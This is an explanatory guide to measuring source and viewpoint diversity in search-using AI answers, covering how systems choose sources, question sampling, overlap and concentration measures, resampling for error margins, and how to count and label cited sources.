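# Measuring viewpoint and source diversity in retrieval-augmented model answers

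## How a search-using model picks sources, and what can be measured

A language model is trained on text gathered up to a certain date, so it lacks information about later events. Many AI products therefore let the model search the web before it answers. The model sends queries to a search engine, reads some of the pages that come back, and writes a reply with links to some of them. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and the reply is a retrieval-augmented answer. ChatGPT and Perplexity produce such answers, as do Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that have appeared above many of its search results since 2024.

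An ordinary search engine gives its user about ten links to choose from, while a retrieval-augmented system chooses the sources for its answer itself. Researchers audit those choices by collecting many answers and counting how often they cite each website and sources on each side of a dispute.

*AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports a survey of nine countries in which 57% of respondents said they had seen or used an AI-generated answer in a search engine during the previous week. The share who had used generative AI to get information was 38%, up from 11% in 2024.

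Few of these readers seem to open the links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. On pages with an AI Overview, people clicked a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% on pages without an overview. The 1% is approximate, though the true figure is probably still small. The researchers re-ran the searches in April, so the overview they saved was not always the one the person had seen. They also saved at most three sources from each overview, so they could miss clicks on the others. On the other hand, some pages appeared both in the overview and among the ordinary results, and a click on one of those counted towards the overview, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely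 to click on links*, a shorter account of the same data.

Searches that trigger an overview tend to be longer and are more often phrased as questions, so comparing searches with and without overviews can't by itself show whether the overviews cause people to click less on ordinary results. Researchers writing in ProMarket describe their randomised experiment from early 2026, in which a browser extension removed the overviews for some of more than 1,000 users. Where an overview appeared, clicks on ordinary results to outside sites fell by 39.8%.

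Surveys suggest that people click through more often than the browsing records show, at least for chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 4% of respondents across 27 markets said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search. Those percentages are of all respondents, but only 9% used chatbots for news, so about four in nine of those users said they click through regularly. As the Institute warns, people remember their own clicking badly and like to seem diligent. The browsing records deserve more weight, though they cover one product in one country for one month. A reader who opens none of the links has only the text of the answer and can't see what the system left out.

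### From the question to the answer

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) studied how AI models respond when a voter asks about the Senate race in their state. Every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026, the 18 days ending with the US midterm elections, they asked the same question about each of the 35 Senate races to five models, including OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, about five for every combination of model, race and day. The question deliberately left open whether the voter wanted to know how to vote, where the candidates stood or who was ahead, so the models had to fill that in.

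A system first either searches or answers from memory. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five generative systems. A version of GPT-4o for which searching was optional consulted less than one page per query on average, while Perplexity's Sonar consulted 14. An answer from memory also has sources in the training data, but outsiders cannot list them. Google similarly chooses whether to show an AI Overview, so an audit of AI Overviews covers only the queries that Google chose to answer. Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google does not publish its criteria for this choice.

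Next the model writes its searches. The Senate study found that models differed widely in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly searched for polls and searched mostly for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote. If every search is about polls, a page about a candidate's tax plan is unlikely to be used in the answer, however fairly the model treats the pages it receives.

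The search engine returns a ranked list, which may differ from the first page of Google results a person would see. Google describes the citations in its AI Overviews as coming from "top web results", but Kirsten and colleagues found that, on average, 53% of the domains that AI Overviews drew on were missing from Google's ordinary top ten for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top hundred. A generative system can therefore use sources further down the rankings than most people would look, and an auditor cannot use the ordinary results page as a substitute for the list the system chose from.

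The model opens some pages from that list and cites a few of them. In the Senate study, about a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either kind. More than half of its citations went to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls. The news outlet cited most was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that aggregates polls.

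Last, the model writes its text, drawing on some cited pages more than others. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with the pages they cited, using 11,000 real search queries. The summaries cited Wikipedia more than any other site and also drew on it most heavily. Social media and discussion forums contributed less to the text than their presence among the cited sources would suggest, by up to 22 percentage points. The number of citations is a poor guide to how much an answer uses each source. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) counted an average of about 7 citations per answer for ChatGPT, 12 for AI Overviews and 16 for Perplexity, and found that answers with fewer citations can use each source more deeply.

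A viewpoint here means a position on a disputed question, or a distinct reason for holding one. A hypothetical example shows how the losses add up. Suppose the web holds 100 relevant pages on a ballot measure, 50 on each side. Of the supporting pages, 40 favor the measure because it would save money and 10 because it would help the environment. Of the opposing pages, 30 reject it as too expensive and 20 as unfair.

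- The model's searches all contain the word "cost". Twenty pages come back, 12 in favour and 8 against, and every one of them is about money.
- The model opens eight of the twenty, 6 in favour and 2 against.
- It cites five, 4 in favour and 1 against, and gives the opposing page half a sentence.

An even split has become four to one, and two of the four viewpoints have disappeared. An auditor who sees only the five citations can report this split but cannot tell how much the wording of the searches, the search engine's ranking and the model's own selection each contributed to it.

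### What an outsider can see

Anyone can see the question, the text of the answer and the links. However, Google's desktop page highlights up to three sources and puts the rest behind a button, and a phone may show none until the user taps "Show more". Two auditors who both count "cited sources" may therefore be counting different lists.

Miyazaki and Thompson could compare models' searches because some systems show them. It is harder to find out which pages a model received and opened. Some companies supply a log of the pages visited, and Strauss and colleagues (2025) used such logs in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* to study pages that models read but did not cite. They warn that most systems seem to list only the pages judged relevant, and that OpenAI seems to trim its logs more strictly than others. For GPT-4o models, 7% of the citations pointed to pages that were not in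 the log. Either the log was incomplete or the model supplied the link from memory, and an outsider can't tell which.

So the evidence is firm about the start and end of the process but patchy about the middle. A study of citations can show that a system cited no opponents of a policy in a thousand answers, but not whether it read any.

### Few, alike or unbalanced

An auditor can count a single page, a web domain or the company that owns the domain as the "source" of a citation, and the choice changes the results. Yahoo, which Claude cited most in the Senate study, carries many articles by other publishers. An auditor who counts domains would credit an AP report on Yahoo's site to Yahoo, while one who traces articles to their publishers would credit it to AP.

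Concentration is the degree to which a few sources receive most of the citations. Diversity is broader and includes how many sources there are, how evenly the citations are spread among them, and how different the sources are from one another. The same definition of diversity can also apply to viewpoints.

Neither kind of number means much without a baseline, the distribution with which the auditor compares the answers. In the Pew data, Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of the sources in AI Overviews and 17% of those in ordinary search results. Against that baseline, the overviews relied slightly less on these three sites. They relied more on government sites, which supplied 6% of the sources in overviews and 2% of those in ordinary results. Ordinary search is only one possible baseline, and it may not be a fair sample of the web.

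These terms let us separate three complaints that audits often conflate: that the sources are few, that they are alike, and that the viewpoints are unbalanced. Suppose someone asks whether their city should charge drivers to enter the centre. The auditor uses a poll of residents as the baseline, and it shows an even split. The answer cites two pages, a university traffic study that favours the charge and a shopkeepers' association survey that opposes it. The sources are few, but they differ in author, method and interest, and the viewpoints are balanced because there is one page on each side.

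Suppose the answer instead cites ten pages, from a ministry, a hospital, a bank, a cycling club and so on, all in favour. By any count of sources this is much better, but the answer no longer cites any opponents. Sources can also be alike without being few or one-sided, as with ten editorials from ten local newspapers, five on each side. (If one company owned all ten papers, an auditor who counts owners would also call them few.) A developer who responds to each of these complaints by adding more links will fix the first answer but won't improve the second.

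A claim that a model cites "few" sources should also specify whether it means within each answer or across many answers. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) sent 712 queries on politics, health and the environment to four systems and found averages of roughly 7 to 15 cited sources per answer, depending on the system. When they pooled all the citations, the Gini coefficient across web domains was 0.68, on a scale of inequality that runs from 0 when every domain gets the same number of citations towards 1 when a single domain gets nearly all. The typical answer therefore cited several sources, but the pooled citations were unequal because some domains appeared in many answers. Neither figure measures the diversity of viewpoints.

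In the Senate study, when two models got the same question on the same day, most pairs had less than 10% of their sources in common. If two models cite ten sources each and share one, that source is a tenth of each list, or one of the 19 distinct sources across both. Low overlap between models doesn't show that any single answer was diverse, since each model could rely on a single, different outlet. It also doesn't show that the voter met different opinions, because AP and PBS may well describe a race in much the same terms.

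The same system also often cites different pages when a query is repeated. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that only 18% of the web pages appeared in both runs of AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary search. This variation might explain part of the gap between two models, although two months is much longer than the single day that Miyazaki and Thompson used. Evidence from Huang and colleagues suggests that the gap has other causes too. Across their 11,000 queries, the 100 domains cited most often by GPT-4o-mini with web search overlapped by only 24% with the top 100 for AI Overviews. Chance differences between runs should largely even out over that many queries, so the two systems do seem to draw on different parts of the web.

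## Choosing the questions and collecting the answers

An auditor can test only a sample of questions, products and days, but usually wants to draw conclusions about many more. How well the results generalize depends most on where the questions came from.

Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, put 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 and 8 December 2025. Google showed an overview for 94.6% of the questions from a Reddit forum for plain explanations, but for only 17.4% of product searches from Amazon. The overall rate, 65.6%, therefore depends on how many queries of each kind the researchers chose to include. The rate for the 5,000 queries from a log of real searches, 51.5%, is the only one of these figures that reasonably estimates how often people see an overview.

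### Four sources of questions

Logs of real users are the best evidence of what people ask, though only for the users of one service at one time. The log that Grossman and colleagues used, ORCAS, dates from 2020 and contains searches that led to a click on a result, so it may lack questions that the results page itself answered. People also write differently to chatbots than to search engines. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, therefore took shopping questions from two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and submitted 117 of them with their original spelling. Because users of those chatbots tend to be interested in technology, the researchers treat the questions as examples of real phrasing and make no claim about how common each one is.

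A sample from a log can also fail to represent the users whose queries were logged. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, drew 80 queries from Search Arena, a collection of 24,000 real interactions with search-using models. They took ten Chinese and ten English queries for each of four purposes, such as looking up a fact or getting a recommendation. This design is good for comparing purposes or languages, but a plain average over the 80 queries describes Search Arena's users only if their queries are also split equally among the eight combinations of language and purpose.

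Results from trending searches apply to whatever was drawing attention in one country during certain weeks. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, collected 13,112 trending keywords from Google Trends and X in the United States between 16 July and 10 August 2025. They added about 40,500 related questions that Google suggested for those keywords, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. Arts and entertainment, people and society, and sports made up 63% of the total, and the controversial questions only 4%, so the overall averages are a poor guide to how these systems handle political disputes. Trending searches are also a bad choice for studying AI Overviews, because few of them produce one. In a separate set that Grossman and colleagues collected, 8.1% of trending searches produced an AI Overview, and the rate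 was lower for topics that had begun trending within the past five days.

Debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, are the natural choice for measuring viewpoints, and some AI Overviews take a side on them. Results from a list of such questions support claims only about the disputes on that list. There is no complete list of disputes to sample from, so whoever compiles the questions decides what counts as disputed. Language models made that decision for the Quora questions.

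A template is a sentence with a blank in it. Grossman and colleagues asked what each politician was "known for", filling in the name of every sitting member of the US Congress and every runner-up in the last election. The Senate study by Miyazaki and Thompson similarly covered all 35 races. Templates can cover a whole population of people or places, and because only the name changes, differences between the answers about two politicians can't come from the wording of the question. But the findings hold only for that wording. An auditor can vary the wording by having a model write the questions. Sielinski (2026) did this with ChatGPT for three types of product in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*. Sielinski, who works at IQRush, concedes that the model may associate a topic with particular sources. The questions could then favour the websites whose citations the audit is counting.

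To estimate how often users get one-sided answers, an auditor needs both debate questions and a log of users' questions. The auditor can use the debate questions to measure how often answers to disputed questions are one-sided, but needs the log to learn how often people ask such questions and how they word them.

### Measuring overlap between two lists

Before comparing systems, the auditor needs a measure of how similar two lists of sources are. Jaccard similarity is the number of sources that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct sources in the two lists together:

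J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Jaccard similarity runs from 0, when two lists share no sources, to 1, when they contain the same sources. The values look lower than most people expect. If two lists of ten pages share five, there are 15 distinct pages, so the similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

Jaccard similarity ignores order, which matters if readers mostly notice the first few links. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the lists. Let A₁ be the share of the first place that the two lists have in common (0 or 1), A₂ the share of the first two places, and so on. Then

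RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The parameter p can be thought of as the probability that a reader, who starts with the first source, goes on to the next after each one. Grossman and colleagues set p at 0.9, which gives the first ten places about 86% of the weight.

Suppose two answers cite three pages each and share one. The Jaccard similarity is 1/5, or 0.20, wherever the shared page stands. If it comes first in both lists, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. If it comes last in both, they are 0, 0 and 1/3. Counting just these three places, and rescaling so that identical lists score 1, RBO is 0.63 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. (Other versions of RBO treat the end of a short list differently and give somewhat different numbers.)

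Grossman and colleagues calculated both measures for exact pages. They compared the systems on the 7,439 queries for which all three returned sources, and tested consistency by running 100 queries twice.

| Lists compared | Jaccard similarity | RBO |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Google Search, two runs | 0.78 | 0.86 |
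| AI Overviews, two runs | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Gemini, two runs | 0.46 | 0.52 |

For lists of ten, a Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means that about three pages are the same, and 0.11 means about two. Two runs of AI Overviews share about eight pages in ten, and two runs of Gemini a little over six. The three systems therefore differ from one another more than chance variation between runs can explain, even though one company runs them all. Ordinary search results show such a gap too. When the researchers compared Google's with Bing's, RBO was only 0.14.

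These repeats of Google Search and AI Overviews were simultaneous. Agreement was much lower in the study by Kirsten and colleagues, who waited two months between runs. If an auditor collects one system's answers in March and another's in May, part of the difference between the two sets of answers will come from the two-month gap.

### Small changes in the question and the setting

Grossman and colleagues also made trivial edits to 200 queries. They changed "what is" to "what's" or the reverse, swapped a name such as "United States" for its abbreviation, and added or removed a question mark. For AI Overviews, RBO fell from 0.69 between two runs of the same query to 0.49 between the original and the edited query. It fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for Google Search, but only from 0.52 to 0.50 for Gemini, whose lists already varied so much between runs that the edits could add little variation. An audit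 with one wording per question can't separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the phrasing. Writing several versions of each question and assigning them at random to the runs addresses this with little extra work.

Location mattered less in this study. Moving the search from Newark to Austin lowered the Jaccard similarity for AI Overviews only from 0.66 to 0.64, while switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered it to 0.55. Both cities are in the same country, so the result doesn't justify ignoring location in an international audit.

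Most of the 11,500 searches went through SerpAPI, a commercial service that fetches Google's results pages automatically. To check that these pages resemble what a person sees, the researchers also ran the 100 test queries by hand on a laptop, signed in to a Google account. Because results vary from run to run, they tested whether a manual and an automated list differed more than two automated lists did. For AI Overviews, the RBO was 0.67 in both comparisons. For Google Search, it was 0.79 between manual and automated lists and 0.81 between automated lists. This is good evidence that automation did not distort the results, though it comes from one person's account. Two manual runs agreed slightly more, at 0.73 for AI Overviews and 0.89 for Google Search, so results may vary less for a signed-in user than they did in the automated runs.

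Answers collected automatically from a company's public page can differ in their sources from answers collected through its API, which lets software send questions directly to a model. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each shopping question to the public ChatGPT site and, a fraction of a second after capturing the answer, to OpenAI's API. They did the same for Gemini. On average, the site and the API had a Jaccard similarity for web domains of only 12.0% with ChatGPT and 14.8% with Gemini, compared with 26.0% and 29.8% for two runs on the same site. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports a wider gap on one set of test questions. The chat product cited 72% of all the pages cited by either, and the API cited 31%, so only about 3% can have been cited by both.

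How well an API represents the product depends on the company. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on mental-health questions, then repeated the audit through the three companies' APIs. Perplexity's API cited nearly the same mix of source types as its website, with no type's share differing by more than 3.5 percentage points. Government sites received 26% of ChatGPT's English citations but 71% of those from OpenAI's API. The researchers could not determine which model the free ChatGPT used, so some of that difference may come from comparing two different models.

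An auditor who wants to describe what readers see should collect answers from the consumer product. The API is better for testing a known model under fixed settings. But the product's terms of service may forbid automated use, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns, and its model can change without notice. Jiang and colleagues repeated each question, sometimes 20 times or more, and found that two of their ChatGPT sessions had silently switched to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs.

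The same list of settings should include login state. Zhang and colleagues had to log in to ChatGPT in 2025, so they switched off its memory of earlier conversations. In *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources*, Southern (2026) reports that most free, logged-out ChatGPT answers were produced without a web search, so results for logged-out users may not apply to subscribers.

### Language

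The mental-health audit provides the clearest evidence on language among these studies. Nguyen and colleagues translated three questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. English answers cited 12.3 sources on average, compared with 9.2 for the other languages and 7.1 for Twi, the lowest. Much of the gap came from answers with no citations. ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers and 23% of its Japanese answers, and AI Overviews cited nothing in 30% of its Hindi answers. Perplexity cited about nine or ten sources in every language.

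Where the sources came from also varied with the language of the question. Only 11% of the citations for Spanish questions went to the national web domains of Spanish-speaking countries. Many others went to Spanish pages on US government sites, which may be of limited use to someone looking for a crisis line in Bogotá. But everyone who collected the answers was in the United States, so the effect of language can't be separated from the effect of location. A Spanish speaker in Madrid might have received more local sources. There were also only three questions per language, and the Spanish version of the crisis question is ungrammatical, which could have affected the search.

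A system may search in a language other than the user's. Jiang and colleagues found that two recent ChatGPT models searched only in English in 67% and 70% of runs on Chinese questions. An auditor who finds few Chinese sources should check the search queries, if the product shows them, before attributing the shortage to the Chinese web.

### More questions or more repeats

With money for 600 answers, should an auditor ask 600 questions once or 30 questions 20 times? Suppose the aim is to estimate the average share of citations per answer that goes to government sites. Some questions naturally lead to more government sources than others. Call the variance between questions B, and the variance between runs of the same question W. With n questions and m runs of each, the variance of the estimated average is

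B/n + W/(n × m)

Asking each question more times reduces only the error from variation between runs, while adding questions also reduces the error from variation between questions. If the standard deviation is 20 percentage points between questions and 15 between runs, 600 questions asked once give a margin of error of about ±2.0 points. The margin is ±3.0 with 200 questions asked three times and ±7.3 with 30 questions asked 20 times. For an overall average, adding questions is therefore better than repeating them, provided new questions cost no more than repeats.

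Repeating questions is useful when the auditor wants to know about individual questions. In the shopping study, the number of distinct domains that ChatGPT displayed per question more than doubled, from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three. Repeats are also needed to tell whether the differences between two systems are larger than the variation within one system's answers to the same question. They also help when the auditor has no more questions to add, as with the Senate races, of which there were only 35. A sensible compromise is to ask most questions once and repeat a random subset, as Grossman and colleagues did.

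The margin of error must reflect the same structure. A common way to calculate it is the bootstrap, in which a computer draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the result for each. Drawing single citations makes the margin too small, because ten citations in one answer usually come from the same few searches and so aren't independent evidence. Suppose 100 answers to 100 questions contain ten citations each, and the correlation between citations in the same answer is 0.2. The variance is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be for independent citations. The 1,000 citations carry as much information as about 360 independent ones, and the correct interval is 1.7 times as wide as the one from resampling single citations.

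The remedy is to resample whole questions. For each of, say, 2,000 new samples, the computer picks 100 questions with replacement, keeps every run and citation belonging to each, and recalculates the score. The middle 95% of these scores form the interval. Jiang and colleagues and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues both resampled by question. Resampling whole answers gives nearly the same interval when each question has one answer, but the interval is too narrow when the same question appears 20 times.

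From 200 queries about running gear, Sielinski estimated that 9.5% of the citations in OpenAI's search product went to tomsguide.com and 6.0% to runnersworld.com. Resampling whole answers gave intervals of about 5.5% to 12.5% and 4.0% to 8.0%, so tomsguide.com may not be ahead. Overlapping intervals are only a rough test, and recalculating the difference between the two sites in each new sample is better. To get an interval five percentage points wide for the most cited sites, Sielinski needed roughly 40 to 50 queries for Gemini, 100 for Perplexity and at least 150 for OpenAI's product. The auditor should fix the number of queries in advance, because OpenAI's intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened again as queries were added, and stopping at a narrow point would exaggerate the precision.

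Resampling one day's answers cannot show how the answers would have differed on another day. On the first of nine days, nationalgeographic.com received 3.2% of Gemini's citations for bird feeders, with an interval of 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over the nine days was 0.5%. Auditors can guard against this by collecting answers over several days, as long as they question every system on the same days.

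### Answers that cite nothing

Zhang and colleagues found that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's contained no citations. Most measures of source diversity are undefined for such answers, but if a study excludes them, its result describes only the answers with citations, which are only part of what readers get.

An auditor could accurately report either Grok or Gemini as citing more sources, depending on whether the average includes answers without citations. The study's totals work out to roughly 1.1 cited sources per query for Grok and 3.3 for Gemini. Among answers with at least one citation, the averages are about 6.2 for Grok and 5.3 for Gemini.

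Leaving out answers without citations also changes the mix of topics. ChatGPT cites sources far more often for travel questions than for education questions (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*). Suppose an audit asks 100 questions on each topic, and 80 of the travel answers but only 20 of the education answers have citations. Dropping the rest leaves a sample that is 80% travel. The simplest solution is to report the no-citation rate for each topic and system next to any diversity score.

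Asking for sources can change the system's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues added "List your Sources." to half their questions. In the consumer products, the average number of citations in English rose from 16.6 to 19.9, almost entirely because of ChatGPT, and the share going to government sites rose by 2.1 percentage points. The effect was much larger in OpenAI's API, where the model searched the web in 12% of requests without the instruction and 88% with it. An audit that always adds the instruction would underestimate how often that model answers from memory when users don't ask for sources.

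Repeating a question until citations appear has a similar effect. Under the mental-health audit's instructions, the people collecting answers were to try again, up to five times, if a product gave no sources. If a product cites nothing half the time, five independent tries will leave only about 3% of questions without a citation. The reported no-citation rates, 14.5% for ChatGPT and 7.1% for AI Overviews, may therefore be too low. They are also hard to compare with the API's rates because the API run had no retries.

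A count of zero must also mean that the answer had no sources. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues recorded "no sources" only when they could see the place where sources would appear and it was empty. If the page failed to load or their software couldn't read it, they recorded the data as missing. AI Overviews add another case, because Google may not show an overview.

### What to archive

Nobody can rerun an audit of a live product and expect the same answers. A good archive lets others check the original counts and repeat the procedure later to measure change. It should contain:

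- every question in its exact wording, including translations, with the list it came from and the rule for selecting it;
- the time, location, device, browser language, login state and subscription of each run, with the model's name if the product shows it;
- the raw answer, including failures and retries, and the search queries where they are visible;
- the code that extracts links and decides when two addresses count as the same page.

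An archive must show where each link appeared in the answer, so a plain list of links isn't enough. In the shopping study, AI Overviews cited an average of 4.9 domains within the text and 5.8 in the panel beside it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved the page as displayed, screenshots, and the data that passed between the browser and the company's servers. Nguyen and colleagues published the complete responses from the API part of their audit.

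Researchers also need to record the cited pages, because a news site may rewrite an article after a model has cited it. Sielinski saved the text of cited pages and calculated a checksum for each, a short code that changes if the text changes. If a system stops citing a page whose checksum hasn't changed, an edit to that page can't be the reason. The method misses some sources because some websites block automated copying and Sielinski's software could not read videos or PDF files.

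## Deciding what counts as one source and labelling it

With the answers archived, the auditor has a long list of links and must decide which of them lead to the same source. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a system's answers about a proposed tax on sugary drinks contain 20 links:

- two to the same AP report on AP's own site, one of them with a tracking code in the address;
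- three to aggregators, of which Yahoo carries the AP report and an article from the Tribune, and MSN carries the AP report;
- six to four local papers with one owner: the AP report and a staff article in the Eastport Courier, the AP report in the Westport Courier, one staff article in the Northport Courier (linked twice), and a staff article in the Southport Courier;
- one to the independent Lakeside Gazette, which also ran the AP report;
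- one to the Tribune's own copy of its article;
- three to different pages of the health ministry;
- one each to Wikipedia, a university, a doctors' association and a soft-drinks association.

| Unit | What the auditor merges at this step | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Nothing | 20 |
| Page | Repeated links to one page | 18 |
| Domain | Pages on one website | 14 |
| Outlet | Aggregators' copies, credited to their publishers | 12 |
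| Original author | Wire copy in newspapers, credited to AP | 10 |
| Owner | The three Courier papers that remain | 8 |

The health ministry is the largest source by domain, with 3 of the 20 links, and AP has 2. Counted by original author, AP has 7, because one of its reports also appears on Yahoo, on MSN and in three local papers. A reader who opened all six copies would get only one news agency's findings.

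The right unit depends on the claim. Pages are best for testing whether two runs returned the same documents. Domains suit claims about which websites AI systems make visible, and other researchers can easily reproduce the count. For claims about which companies gain readers, the auditor should count by owner and credit the wire copy to the paper that ran it. The Courier company then has 6 links, more than any other owner. To claim that several independent sources support an answer, the auditor has to trace each article to whoever did the reporting.

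Even counting pages takes rules. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) counts each address once per answer, after removing tracking codes, "www." and final slashes. YouTube identifies each video in the part of the address that often holds tracking codes, so deleting that whole part would merge every video into one page. Gemini sends some links through a redirect service, and where a redirect had expired, the study could identify only the website. A byline helps identify wire copy, but newspapers sometimes drop it or cut the last paragraphs, so the auditor also needs to compare the texts.

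### Platforms that cite their own sites

Li, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, put 500 questions to Google and the Chinese search engine Baidu, in English and in Chinese translation. For the Chinese questions, the sources Baidu's AI overviews cited most were mainly Baidu's own services, including its encyclopedia Baike, its publishing platform Baijiahao and its question-and-answer site Zhidao. One host name (a site's full name, such as baike.baidu.com) received 27.1% of the references in these overviews, compared with 6.6% for the top host in Google's Chinese overviews.

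The researchers counted each host name separately, so these services appear as different sources. Merging them under their owner would increase Baidu's largest share further.

The counting rule behind the 27.1% share is unclear. Li and colleagues write that each host counts at most once per overview, but with 410 overviews and 6,154 references, that rule would limit any host's share to 6.7% (410/6,154). The published share must therefore include repeated references within an overview. The list of top hosts still shows that Baidu relies heavily on its own sites, but the 27.1% isn't comparable with audits that count each host once.

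Outside publishers and individuals write the articles on Baijiahao, just as they make most of the videos on YouTube, which Google owns. Ten Baijiahao articles could count as ten sources by author but one by owner. To argue that a company favours its own services, an auditor should count by owner and compare the result with a baseline. Grossman and colleagues made this comparison and found that AI Overviews and Gemini were significantly more likely than Google's ordinary search to retrieve content from Google's own sites. The Baidu audit didn't compare the AI overviews with Baidu's ordinary results, so it can't show whether the overviews favoured Baidu's own services more than its ordinary search did.

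### Pages written by AI

Tracing an article to its author is harder when the author may be a language model. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos collected the 26,266 distinct pages that four systems cited in answer to their 712 queries. They could extract the text of 73% of these pages, and a commercial detector called Pangram classed about 16% of those as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. (The figures for individual systems seem to be shares of nearly all the cited pages, including those the software couldn't read, so they are low compared with the overall 16%.)

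Pangram made no mistakes on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent models. But it did not flag 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, although the researchers couldn't confirm that AI had written every article. If it also missed 31% of the AI-written pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would actually be AI-written.

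A system can cite many AI-written pages without preferring them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the websites most central to the web's network of links and 27.5% on the least central. Cited pages follow a similar pattern. The 25 domains that the four systems cited most received 23.8% of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages. A system that cites many obscure websites will look diverse by most counts but will probably also cite more AI-written text.

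Whether such a page is an independent source depends on where its content came from, which a detector can't determine. Some flagged pages were on PubMed Central, a US government archive of journal articles, but a scientist who uses a model to polish a report of new data has still produced new data. Another 28 flagged pages came from factually.co, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool". If one of its pages summarises three news reports that the answer also cites, the answer gains another link without any additional evidence.

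Disclosure won't help separate these cases, because Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no statement of AI involvement. A workable approach is to report the source count with and without the flagged pages, and to trace a sample of those pages back to the material they draw on.

### Type, country and reliability

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) labelled 366,087 citations from real conversations in Search Arena, the collection from which Jiang and colleagues drew their 80 queries. The conversations date from March to May 2025, and the answers come from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity.

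To find the type of each site, Yang compared the 83,533 cited domains with a list of news websites, identified government and university sites by their domain endings, and classified the 200 most cited domains by hand. News received 9% of the citations, but 60.1% went to domains with no label, so the study doesn't show how many went to other types of site, such as businesses or campaign groups. The news list was broad enough to include the portals Yahoo and Sohu, the weather site AccuWeather, and BioMed Central, which publishes scientific journals. Domain endings can also be misleading. PubMed Central's address ends in .gov, and *Synthetic Sources?* counts it as a government site, although academics wrote most of the articles on it.

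A country label may refer to the owner, the newsroom or the audience. The BBC's Hindi service has its own local journalists but shares the domain bbc.com with the English service, so a label for the whole domain would mark it as British. Language needs a separate label. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six models about facts from that day's BBC reports in six languages. When answering Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, which an auditor would have missed by labelling Wikipedia only as an encyclopedia. Their accuracy in Hindi was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages.

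Reliability labels usually come from organisations such as NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose staff rate news sites. Yang used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several such ratings, with 0.5 as the threshold for high quality. By this standard, high-quality outlets received 96.2% of OpenAI's news citations, 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's.

The ratings covered only 71.5% of the news domains, and those domains received 80.8% of the news citations. Gaps of this size make the overall share of reliable citations uncertain. Suppose 80% of citations go to rated outlets, and 95% of those citations are to reliable ones. The overall share could then be anywhere from 76%, if every unrated outlet is unreliable, to 96%, if every one is reliable. The unrated outlets in Yang's study include the Chinese portals 163.com and Sina and the Russian news site RBC, so it would be rash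 to assume that they resemble the rated ones.

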